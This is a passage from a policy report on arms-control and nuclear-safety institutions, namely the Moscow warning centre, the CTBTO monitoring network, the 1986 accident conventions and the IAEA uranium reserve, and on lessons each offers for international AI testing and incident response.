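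The disagreement over legal terms therefore stopped construction, but it lasted so long mainly because nobody with enough authority took the trouble to settle it. Collina adds a second cause of delay, Russian concern about the Bush administration's plans for missile defence. Legal talks continued despite this concern, but it gave Russia's leaders a reason to hold back even if the lawyers reached agreement.

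Some experts also doubted the centre's value. At the 2001 seminar, Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that Russia would not rely on American information when relations were tense, and that the United States should instead help Russia repair its own warning system. Steinbruner thought the centre would probably be modestly helpful in normal times but might fail in a confrontation, when its limited data could increase suspicion. Governments that shared these doubts would have had less reason to compromise over taxes.

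### Two arrangements that worked

The Americans and Russians had already run a temporary version of the centre, because people feared that computers would mishandle the change of date to 2000 and that warning systems might fail. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, 18 Russian officers worked with American counterparts at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near the main American warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain but not inside it. Both sides reportedly got on well, and the new year brought no serious problems.

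The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have lasted much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set them up, and the American centre began work on 1 April 1988. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. The two centres exchange official messages about nuclear weapons and arms-control agreements around the clock.

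| | Joint Data Exchange Center | Year-2000 centre | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A Moscow building that needed renovation | An existing American air base | A government office in each capital |
| Staff sent abroad | 16 Americans | 18 Russian officers | None |
| Law | Liability agreement required before construction | No renovation abroad to insure or tax | No foreign host or joint building |
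| Money | Equal shares, if funds were available | Presumably paid mostly by the United States | Each country pays for its own office |
| Outcome | Never opened | Ran for under four weeks, as a temporary measure | Opened in 1988 |

The Colorado centre avoided most of the later dispute because the United States hosted it. American equipment did not have to cross the Russian border, and no American contractor had to work under Russian law. The visitors would still have needed some legal protection, but for less than a month. The centre also had a deadline that nobody could postpone. It opened only months after the quarrel over Yugoslavia had stopped talks on the permanent centre, so poor relations alone did not make cooperation impossible. The Moscow centre differed in both site and deadline, so this comparison can't show which mattered more.

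The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers needed even less from a host. Each government chose its own building, hired its own staff and set its own budget, so the two governments had no joint construction bill to divide. The link between the centers also proved easy to adapt. In 2013, according to the White House, the two countries agreed to use it for questions about serious cybersecurity incidents. The US–China incident channel announced in 2026 has a similar purpose.

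These offices could not have replaced everything planned for Moscow, because they carry messages that a government has decided to send. The JDEC would have let officers compare American and Russian data on adjacent screens during a launch. If an unexplained missile were in the air with perhaps fifteen minutes left, drafting and translating an official message might take too long. A shared room would have been most useful in this situation, provided that the officers trusted the data they saw.

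The two governments tied routine launch notices to the JDEC, although the notices did not need a shared centre. In December 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a memorandum on announcing missile launches in advance. The JDEC was to store the notices, according to FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*. The State Department's account of the 2008 meeting says that the disputes over tax and liability also held up this agreement. The governments could presumably have started sending the notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and moved them to the JDEC in Moscow later.

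Cooperation also faltered under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on missiles that required no joint facility. Russia had announced its launches under the code for years, but Collina reports that it stopped in about 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. In May 2010 the United States agreed to announce most of its own launches, reportedly in the hope that Russia would start again.

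## The nuclear-test monitoring network built before its treaty took force

States have built most of a worldwide network to monitor nuclear tests, although the treaty behind it, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has never entered into force. The Moscow warning centre, by contrast, had an agreement in force but no building. The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the network, known as the International Monitoring System. The plan is for 337 facilities in 89 countries, and 307 of them met the required technical standard at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

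The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 named states, which took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of these ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has 179 ratifications in all, but any one of these nine states can keep it out of force.

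### How the signatories started early

The treaty requires its monitoring system to be working on the day the treaty enters into force, so the signatories needed a body to build and test the system beforehand. They set up a Preparatory Commission to do this in November 1996, less than two months after the first signatures. Its secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. The permanent organisation will exist only once the treaty is in force, but the commission already uses its name.

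The commission's mandate includes "provisional operation" of the stations and the data centre, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). In practice, the commission runs the network as a long trial and gives members the results in the meantime.

A state joins the commission by signing the treaty, and all 187 signatories owe a yearly contribution whether or not they have ratified it. Egypt, Israel, China and Russia had all paid their 2025 contributions in full by the end of that year, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). Russia had revoked its ratification two years earlier. Signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organisation's treaty, by contrast, would normally owe nothing until they ratified it.

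Provisional operation probably did little to discourage the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needs. It may remove one reason to ratify, because signatories already receive the data. But most of the nine have nuclear weapons or are near a rival that does, and access to earthquake recordings would hardly have decided whether they ratified.

### From an explosion to a bulletin

The network uses four kinds of station. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air, and some also measure radioactive gases. The first three kinds can locate an explosion and show how large it was, but they may not distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Radioactive material is better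 evidence that an explosion was nuclear, though it can take days to drift to a station and may never escape from a deep tunnel.

Radioactive xenon is always in the air, which makes a faint trace hard to interpret. The CTBTO has mobile detectors at three places in Japan to measure this background.

The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, mostly in near real time. Software there groups signals from the same event, and analysts check the results before the centre sends them to members. The member states then judge whether somebody has tested a nuclear weapon, so the secretariat does not have to accuse one of the countries that pay for it. Members can also check the secretariat's work, since about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states have access to the data.

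### Three hundred facilities, then seven

The CTBTO certified its first facilities in 2000, and the number rose quickly, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. A station in Argentina and a laboratory in South Africa brought the total to 300 on 13 December 2019, as the CTBTO's *CTBT verification system hits 300 certified facilities!* announced. The CTBTO certified only seven more in the next six years.

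| Facility | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Average data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 95.5% (particles) |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | – |
| Total | 337 | 307 | – |

Of the 30 facilities that lack certification, 28 are stations and two are laboratories. Eight of the stations have their equipment in place, two are under construction, five are in contract talks, and work has not started on the other 13. The account of the 300th certification describes the last sites as the hardest, both logistically and politically. A station may have to be built on a remote island, and its host country has to agree to it. CTBTO says political agreements have brought progress in countries where there had been little or none.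 The only station it certified in 2025 was in China.

The host countries' legal terms have caused much less trouble than they did in Moscow. CTBTO wants each host to sign a facility agreement that exempts its equipment from tax and customs duty and gives it legal immunity. Of the 89 hosts, 50 have signed an agreement and 42 have one in force, so more than half still have none in force. CTBTO says the agreements make repairs quicker and cheaper, which suggests that lacking one mostly causes delay and expense.

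The CTBTO had multiple sites to work on, so it could begin in countries that were ready, and a dispute with one host did not delay stations elsewhere. Local institutions also operate many of the stations, so a host often deals with its own scientists rather than a foreign contractor.

### What the members have paid

CTBTO's members owe assessed contributions, as do the members of the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Each CTBTO member's share follows the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on the size of a country's economy, adjusted for the difference between UN and CTBTO membership. The budget for 2025 was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. CTBTO gives the total as $139.3 million, but this counts one euro as one dollar. At the exchange rate in CTBTO's background document, the total was about $149 million.

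Members approved the equivalent of about $3.15 billion between 1997 and 2025. About 18 per cent, $558 million, went into the fund for installing and upgrading stations. Roughly 62 per cent went to other verification work, such as the data centre, maintenance and inspection training.

The stations are also getting old. In 2025, the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified facilities. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were close to failing. It needed a ship to repair an undersea cable at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean.

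The members nevertheless froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 at its 2025 level. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the budget would buy about $8 million less in 2027 than in 2025. The EU (2026) told the commission's finance working group in May 2026 that it shared concerns about the effect of the freeze on the network's upkeep.

Host countries pay for the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, apart from the cost of sending and authenticating the data. This is in effect a compulsory in-kind contribution under the treaty. Many developing countries struggle with it, and the EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped to repair some of their stations. Two Indonesian stations came back into operation in 2025 after such repairs. On average, the auxiliary stations deliver only slightly less data than the primary ones, so the arrangement works acceptably well, though an average can hide a station that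 has sent no data for years.

### When a large member pays late

By the end of 2024, the CTBTO had collected 95.4 per cent of that year's dollar contributions and 93.4 per cent of the euro contributions. By the end of 2025, it had collected 84.3 and 83.5 per cent of the contributions for that year. If the contributions due matched the budget, members still owed about $12.8 million and €9.5 million for 2025.

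By then 104 states had paid in full, 20 had paid in part, and 63 had paid nothing. Most of the 63 owe very little. The United States was among the 20 that had paid in part. The CTBTO's list gives no amounts, but the United States probably accounts for most of the shortfall, because it was by far the largest economy that had not paid in full.

Payments from the largest contributors looked worse in 2026. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 23 August, 95 states had paid in full and 27 in part, including China and Russia. The United States was on neither list, so it had not yet paid any of its contribution for the year. The August figures are too early to compare with the December totals, because some governments pay late every year.

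CTBTO had a surplus of $26.1 million from earlier years to help it through. Its members gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it, and most of that sum went on maintaining the stations. But this was one-time money, and in May 2026 the EU asked the secretariat to share its contingency plans in case contributions remained unpaid.

Voluntary gifts are too small to replace a large member's share. The EU has given more than €36 million since 2006, or an average of under €2 million a year. The United States gave voluntary help in 2025 even though it had not paid its full contribution. It has also supplied software for the data centre.

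The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows how quickly missing payments can disrupt a treaty body's work. In November 2026 it lacked a quarter of its $91 million budget, largely because of missing American payments, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had reportedly paid 20 per cent of the €17 million it owed for the year. The OPCW had used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause its operations in December, including some work that donors were partly funding. The OPCW's treaty has been in force since 1997, so bringing the test-ban treaty into force would not by itself secure the CTBTO's income.

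### North Korea's tests and tsunami warnings

The best evidence that the network works comes from North Korea, which never signed the treaty. It announced tests in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. The network detected all six, according to CTBTO (2026), and members received the data in near real time.

Twenty-two stations helped locate the first test, and 189 helped locate the last. The area in which the data centre placed the explosion shrank from 880 square kilometres to 109. Part of this improvement came from the additional stations, but the last explosion was also about two units higher in magnitude, so its seismic waves were roughly a hundred times larger and much easier to record.

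North Korea's nuclear tests were fairly easy cases for the network because the country wanted the world to know about them. A government that wanted to hide a test would make it much smaller. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). But the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, and every instrument has a detection limit. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and the network's data have not settled the dispute.

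Nuclear tests are rare, so on most days the network is more useful for earthquake and tsunami services than for detecting tests. The CTBTO had tsunami-warning agreements with 22 states at the end of 2025, including Cuba and Peru, which joined that year. It also gives researchers in 13 countries free access to selected data for work on subjects such as marine life and climate change.

Diplomats mention these benefits when they defend the treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Germany called the network a "smoke detector" and pointed to its early warnings of earthquakes, eruptions and tsunamis. Civil uses can help a ministry justify its payment in a year without a nuclear test, but they are unlikely to be the main reason states pay. Only about one signatory in eight has a tsunami agreement, and Mongolia,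 Switzerland and other landlocked countries paid in full in 2025. Germany also noted that the warnings benefit countries outside the treaty, so a state that cared only about tsunamis could let others pay.

### Inspectors who have to wait

The network can detect a suspicious explosion, but states can request an on-site inspection only after the treaty has entered into force. In an inspection, a team would fly over the area, record aftershocks, take samples and look for escaped radioactive gas. CTBTO could narrow the location of North Korea's last test to 109 square kilometres, but nobody had the right under the treaty to inspect the area.

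The CTBTO has still prepared for on-site inspections. At the end of 2025, 33 of its 325 fixed-term staff worked in the inspection division. Member states and the secretariat have provided a roster of about 240 trained or partly trained "surrogate inspectors", who have other jobs. The organization stores its inspection equipment at a centre in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, along with cargo pods for flying it to a site. In 2025 a team tested underground surveying methods in a Slovak cave area.

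The largest exercises simulate a whole inspection, so they need a country willing to lend its territory and let in people, aircraft and equipment. The CTBTO held one in Kazakhstan in 2008 and another in Jordan in 2014, and planned the third for Sri Lanka in 2025. Sri Lanka withdrew that February, and Namibia then agreed to host the exercise in 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

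One reason to pay for inspectors who can't yet inspect is that training takes years, and the treaty would be much weaker if it entered into force without a team. A cheaper plan might have kept the designs and a small core of instructors, and postponed the rest until the last ratifications seemed near, but the treaty's 180-day waiting period would have been too short to train a new team. Members are therefore paying to be ready for an entry into force that has come no closer for years.

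### What AI testing could borrow

The preparatory commission is the easiest feature to copy. An AI treaty could oblige each state to contribute from the day it signs, and let a small secretariat hire staff and write tests while legislatures debate ratification. The founders would have to write these terms into the first agreement, since states that had signed on easier terms would have little reason to accept them later. They could also copy the way the CTBTO spreads its work across many hosts.

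The annual checks on laboratories would also work for AI. CTBTO has its radionuclide laboratories take proficiency tests every year to see whether their results are reliable. The AI institutes did something similar in their 2024 pilot and could repeat it every year with a model that anyone can download. This would take some computing and a few weeks of staff time.

The seismic stations have no close equivalent in AI. A shock wave from a test in North Korea crosses the border, so a station in another country can record it without North Korea's permission. An unreleased AI model on a company's servers emits no comparable signal. Evaluators can usually get some access to a model after its release, but a warning at that point may come too late. Satellite images of a data centre might show how much electricity a company can use, but not whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

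Governments could try to build monitoring into AI hardware. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends research on ways to verify international limits on AI development, including controls embedded in AI chips. Such controls might reveal how a chip is being used even if its owner doesn't want to disclose it. But the chip's maker would have to install them, and the maker's government would have to allow or require it.

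Testing an unreleased model is closer to an on-site inspection than to seismic monitoring, because the developer has to give evaluators access. The CTBTO has spent almost thirty years preparing for inspections without gaining the right to carry one out. An AI preparatory commission could end up in the same position, with trained evaluators and secure computers but no right to see a new model. In the meantime, it could hold realistic exercises if developers lent it older models with full access to their internals, as Kazakhstan and Jordan lent their territory for the CTBTO's exercises.

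## Help after nuclear accidents under the 1986 conventions

In September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine, states adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents. One obliges a state to warn others of an accident, and the other sets the terms for requesting and giving help. Specialists who help come at the invitation of the country in trouble, so they don't need a right of entry like the one the test-ban treaty will give its inspectors once it takes effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a centre that handles both the warnings and the requests. The centre is the closest older model for an international AI incident facility, because it combines a notification line, analysts and teams on call.

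Each convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, whereas 44 named states must ratify the test-ban treaty. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The assistance convention entered into force in February 1987. It had 129 parties in mid-2025, and Verdragenbank's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* records that Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined later that year.

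### When a state has to warn others

According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2019), a government must notify others of an accident if radioactive material has been released or is likely to be, and the release has crossed or could cross a border. The release must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention covers all reactors, as well as nuclear waste, medical isotopes and power sources in spacecraft. It also applies to private operators, but their government must give the notification.

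That government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the composition of the release, the weather and its own protective measures, and keep this information up to date. The IAEA passes the first warning to all parties. Every party must have a contact point that others can reach at any time.

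The threshold does not specify a radiation dose, so the government responsible for the accident has to judge whether it has been reached. This makes delay possible, although the words "may" and "likely" mean a government should not wait for proof. Below the threshold, notification is voluntary.

A requirement that effects could cross a border would exclude very few AI incidents, since an attack by an AI agent can reach another country in seconds. States would need a threshold based on severity, as in Gomez and colleagues' procedure for sorting incidents. But they could copy the nuclear rule, which covers likely releases as well as actual ones, and require a warning before harm occurs.

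### Asking for help

Under the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2019), any party that needs help may ask another party directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident happened in a different country. The requesting party should describe the help it needs or, if it cannot, work this out with the party providing it. It may also ask other countries to treat patients or take people in temporarily.

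A state that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, and must give the requesting state an answer, which may be a refusal. The IAEA must offer its own available resources, forward the request to states that may have what is needed, and coordinate the help if the requesting state asks it to.

### Who directs the helpers and who pays

The convention settles most of the awkward terms in advance.

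| Matter | Default rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The requesting state directs the operation on its territory; the helpers' own leader supervises their staff and equipment | The two states may agree otherwise |
| Costs | The requesting state reimburses the helper, unless the help is free | The helper may waive or postpone payment at any time |
| Immunity | Helpers whom the requesting state has accepted are immune from arrest and lawsuits over their work | A state may opt out when it joins |
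| Tax | Helpers pay no tax on their work or duty on the equipment they bring | A state may opt out when it joins |
| Claims for damage | The requesting state does not sue the helpers, takes over other people's claims against them, and pays for their injuries and lost equipment | Wilful misconduct; a state may opt out fully, or only for gross negligence |

A state deciding whether to help for free must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. A state that receives free help may still have to pay for damaged equipment. Suppose a mission costs €300,000, and a survey vehicle worth €200,000 becomes too contaminated to use again. If the helper charges for its work, the requesting state owes €500,000. If the helper waives its costs, the requesting state still owes €200,000 for the vehicle, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

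These are much the same issues that held up the Moscow warning centre. The assistance convention protects the helper's officials and the companies acting for it, which is the protection the Americans wanted for their building contractor. States probably found this easier to accept for a short emergency visit they had requested. They could also join without accepting every clause. Algeria, for example, is not bound by the main rules on immunity, tax and claims, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. A team going to Algeria might therefore have to negotiate these terms during the emergency.

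An AI treaty could copy the rules on costs and claims with few changes. The rule on direction would need more changes, because AI specialists may never travel to the country that asks for help. If an agent running on American servers attacks a hospital in Kenya, Kenya can direct the work at the hospital but has no authority over the servers. The treaty would also have to require the country where the model is running to get the developer or server company to cooperate.

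### The centre and its borrowed teams

The IAEA set up its Incident and Emergency Centre in 2005, as the use of nuclear technology grew and governments worried more about malicious use, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*. The centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to the Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. The IAEA says governments send notifications and requests through a secure website with over 1,400 registered users in more than 150 countries.

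The centre relies heavily on the Response and Assistance Network (RANET) for help in the field. RANET is a register of what states are prepared to lend. Member states decided in 2000 to create it, and Finland, Mexico, Sri Lanka and the United States made the first pledges. States can register skills such as decontamination, dose assessment and the analysis of soil or food. The United Arab Emirates has registered skills including radiation surveys and medical support, but its government still has to approve each request, according to Gulf Today (2024).

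Countries largely pay to keep their own teams ready, so their contribution to the network is in kind. The convention lets a helper recover the cost of a mission but provides no payment for earlier training and maintenance. One registered team, a centre for treating radiation injuries, belongs to the US Department of Energy, according to REAC/TS's *Response Assistance Network (RANET) Asset*. Such teams also serve their own countries, so they are useful even in years without a foreign request. The European Union's cyber reserve instead pays commercial responders a retainer.

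RANET has grown slowly, from 30 members in 2016 (IAEA, 2016) to 41 in November 2023 (IAEA, 2023). The IAEA reports that it had 43 by the end of 2024, a third of the convention's parties at the time. All parties must tell the IAEA what they could lend "within the limits of their capabilities", and registering with RANET is one way to do this. Some of the 86 parties that hadn't registered may have nothing to lend, but the wording also makes it easy for a government to do nothing.

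### How often states use it

The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response* gives yearly figures for 2005 to 2019. The table groups them and adds the agency's figures for 2020.

| Period | Events recorded | Events with a response by the centre | Offers of help | Assistance missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 872 | 140 | 32 | 6 |
| 2010–2014 | 931 | 151 | 61 | 11 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,262 | 195 | 31 | 5 |
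| 2020 | 177 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3,242 | 540 | 125 | 23 |

The centre therefore sent one mission for about every 140 events it recorded, or three missions every two years. Most events did not need a mission. The centre responded to only a sixth of them, and many of those responses would have been just exchanges of information.

The centre also counts many more events than it receives formal notifications. Its count includes events it learned about from earthquake alerts or the news, and some that turned out not to involve radiation. The centre recorded 178 events in 2024. In roughly the year to mid-2025, governments reported 35 events through the secure website (IAEA, 2025). The periods do not match exactly, but the figures suggest that governments reported about one event in five this way.

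### Honduras, Beirut and Fukushima

In October 2010 a Mexican team from the network went to San Pedro Sula, Honduras, to inspect a recovered radioactive caesium source of a kind used in cancer treatment. A stray source like this can seriously injure anyone who handles it but is unlikely to affect a neighbouring country, so Honduras probably had no duty to notify anyone. It could still get help, because assistance does not depend on a duty to notify.

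Lebanon used the network after the Beirut port explosion on 4 August 2020. The 2020 edition of the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response* describes the mission. Lebanese scientists had already surveyed the site and found nothing unusual, but their government asked the IAEA for an independent check. Four experts from Denmark and France and four IAEA staff measured radiation around the city, and laboratories in France and Switzerland analysed samples. The measurements and samples showed only natural background radiation. The team also helped confirm that radioactive sources in two hospitals near the port were safe, and left detection equipment behind.

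Lebanon had no duty to notify other states, since there was no radioactive release. But it requested assistance, which the IAEA provided through RANET, the network that puts the assistance convention into practice. The mission took place more than a month after the explosion, which was soon enough to reassure the public, but people would have needed advice much earlier if the blast had spread radioactive material.

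The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was far larger. A tsunami cut off the cooling, three reactors melted down, and radioactive material escaped into the air and sea. Under the notification convention, Japan had to warn other states once a release that might be significant for them became likely. The IAEA counted only one assistance mission worldwide that year, so the assistance network played a small part at most. The IAEA's figures are not broken down by country, so it is unclear from them whether Japan formally invoked the assistance convention. They may also leave out other visits, such as fact-finding missions.

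Japan had a large nuclear industry and could ask its allies directly for help. The United States sent aircraft and specialists to survey the contamination. A network that lends small teams is more useful to a country with few radiation specialists than to one that has many but faces an enormous accident.

The year of the Fukushima accident had the fewest recorded events in the series, 105. Fukushima was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl but counted as one event, so yearly totals are a poor measure of the centre's workload.

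### Why there are so few missions

There are few assistance missions, probably mainly because serious radiation accidents are rare and most countries can deal with small ones. The notification threshold may explain why there are few formal warnings, but it doesn't apply to missions, since a state can request help with an accident of any size.

Some governments may be reluctant to ask for help because calling in foreign experts can look like an admission that the authorities have lost control, and because the requesting state takes on possible costs and legal claims. The convention reduces the embarrassment a little by requiring helpers to protect confidential information and to try to coordinate public statements with their hosts. From 2005 to 2020 the IAEA made 125 offers of help but carried out 23 missions, so around a hundred offers led to no mission. That figure is a rough upper limit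 on how often embarrassment or fear of the cost kept the IAEA's teams out after an offer, and the real number is probably much lower because many of these governments will have managed alone.

Part of the gap also comes from states helping each other directly. The convention allows this, but the IAEA's mission count would not normally include it, so states may rarely use the centre and still use the convention often. The count may also leave out deliveries of equipment, such as those Ukraine has received through RANET during the war. Recent requests for equipment have led the IAEA and some member states to review the network's standard forms.

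### Testing a service that rarely gets a call

Tests are a better measure of success for a service like this than the number of missions. In the most basic test, only 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a message from the IAEA in 2024, down from 51 per cent in 2023. At the 2024 rate, a country warning three neighbours of a real accident would hear back from all three only 7 per cent of the time, assuming each contact point responded independently. A real alarm would surely get more attention than a test, but the convention requires these contact points to be available continuously.

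War can also cut off communication. In March 2026, during military operations in Iran, the IAEA's centre tried to contact the Iranian nuclear regulator and got no response, the IAEA (2026) told its board.

The large exercises are more encouraging. In June 2025 Romania hosted a 36-hour simulation of a severe accident at its Cernavodă power plant. Romania made a mock request for help, and field teams from eight countries, including Canada, Israel and the United States, practised measuring radiation there. The exercise tested the request, the travel and the teams' ability to work together, but not how quickly a team would leave without warning, because the organisers had spent months preparing.

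An AI incident facility could start in much the same way, with a few permanent staff and a register of specialists who already work for national AI institutes. This would cost far less than a full standing team. But the facility's members would have to approve most deployments in advance, because a cyber attack could be over before a ministry had decided whether to release its experts. They should also hold drills with AI developers to measure the time between a request and the first useful advice.

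## The international uranium reserve no state has drawn on

The IAEA also owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which it keeps in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel anywhere else. No state appears to have taken any of it since the reserve, known as the LEU Bank, opened in 2019. Unlike radiation specialists, who work at home between missions abroad, the uranium has no other use while it is in reserve.

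Most power reactors need uranium that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment plants raise the share, and the same equipment can raise it to about 90 per cent, enough for a bomb. Many countries buy enriched uranium from a few foreign suppliers, whose governments could stop the sales in a political dispute. The buyer could then justify building its own enrichment plant, which would worry its neighbours because the plant could also produce material for weapons. Iran has long defended its enrichment programme partly by arguing that foreign suppliers proved unreliable after its 1979 revolution.

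Arms Control Today (2015) traces the idea of an international reserve to a 1953 speech in which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a "bank of fissionable material" for peaceful uses. The present reserve needed a private donor to get started.

### A private pledge with two conditions

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for the reserve. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, the pledge required governments to add $100 million and the IAEA to approve the reserve. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that the original deadline was two years, but NTI extended it by a year three times.

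The amounts below come from NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank*, except Kazakhstan's, which JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, lists.

| Donor | Amount | Date of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| NTI | $50 million | September 2006 |
| United States | $49.54 million | December 2007 |
| Norway | $5 million | February 2008 |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million | August 2008 |
| European Union | Up to €24.4 million (about $32 million) | December 2008 |
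| Kuwait | $10 million | March 2009 |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus hosting | – |

These add up to about $157 million, although the IAEA gives the total as $150 million. The difference may arise because the EU pledged a maximum amount in euros, and the euro later fell against the dollar.

NTI's offer seems to have worked well as a challenge to governments, which promised twice as much within 30 months, though the United States might have given money anyway. The deadline was less effective, because NTI could hardly refuse extensions without ending a project it wanted. Governments met the financial condition during the first extension, but the IAEA's approval took two more.

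Private seed money also suits a uranium reserve better than it would an AI laboratory. The IAEA had to buy the uranium only once, and could sell it if the reserve closed. A laboratory spends much of its money on salaries, so one opened with a similar gift might need new funding a few years later. A donor could reduce this risk by giving only if governments commit to paying ten years of running costs.

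### From the vote to the first delivery

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the reserve on 3 December 2010. Twenty-eight countries voted for it, none voted against, six abstained and Pakistan was absent. A year earlier, eight countries had opposed a Russian plan for a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. Horner's sources attribute the different result to American lobbying, longer consultations and a change in the Board's membership. According to Horner's list of votes, none of the eight earlier opponents voted for the 2010 reserve. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board, and Pakistan missed the vote.

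Many developing countries objected to early proposals that would have made recipients give up enrichment. The IAEA's plan therefore promised that their right to build their own fuel industries "shall remain intact". This made the reserve easier to accept but removed the most direct way it could have limited enrichment, since a country may buy from the reserve and still build an enrichment plant.

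Kazakhstan, the only country that had shown interest in hosting the reserve, formally offered to do so in July 2011. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host-state agreement in August 2015. The IAEA also needed a technical agreement with the energy ministry and a contract with the operator, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA negotiated transit rights with Russia and China. The building opened in August 2017.

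The IAEA ordered the uranium in 2018 from Orano of France and Kazatomprom of Kazakhstan. Orano's 32 cylinders arrived in October 2019 after more than four weeks by truck, ship and train. Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 in December.

A lack of money can't explain most of the delay, because the donors had pledged enough ten years before the first delivery. Russia filled its own reserve much faster. The Board approved the Angarsk plan in November 2009, and the state nuclear company Rosatom announced on 1 December 2010 that 120 tonnes were in store, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia paid for the uranium and kept it on its own territory, so it had no foreign host to negotiate with.

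A country in a dispute with Russia could hardly rely on a Russian reserve, which was the reason for having one under IAEA control. But the IAEA's reserve also depends partly on Russia. A Russian plant enriched the uranium that Kazatomprom supplied, and the IAEA's agreed routes out of Kazakhstan run through Russia and China.

The host negotiations were slow but succeeded, unlike those over the Moscow warning centre. Kazakhstan had volunteered, saw a diplomatic benefit in hosting, and had a licensed site with the necessary staff and guards. According to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (2026), the reserve takes up 900 square metres and holds less than a tenth of the nuclear material the plant once stored for its own production.

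### How long the money lasts

The IAEA has given three different periods that the same $150 million would cover. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, said in August 2015 that the money would cover the first ten years of operation. When the second delivery arrived, the IAEA (2019) said the money would cover "at least 20 years". Jawerth's later article for the agency, *Fully Stocked and Operational*, gives the end date as 2036.

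The increase from 10 years to 20 probably reflects the price of the uranium, which the IAEA did not know in 2015. In January 2010 its staff expected $150 million to buy and deliver only 60 to 80 tonnes. The IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* (2010) valued Russia's 120 tonnes at about $250 million, or $2.1 million a tonne. At that price, 90 tonnes would have cost about $188 million, more than the whole fund. The IAEA bought 90 tonnes and had enough left for years of running costs, so it must have paid far less. World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank* explains that the IAEA keeps the price secret to avoid disturbing the market.

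The 2036 date seems to depend on when the 20 years start. Counting from 2016, when the IAEA was already preparing the site, gives 2036, while counting from the first delivery gives 2039. Donors would do best to plan for 2036, because it comes from the latest of the three estimates. On the 2015 estimate, the money would have run out in 2029.

### What a state must do to get the uranium

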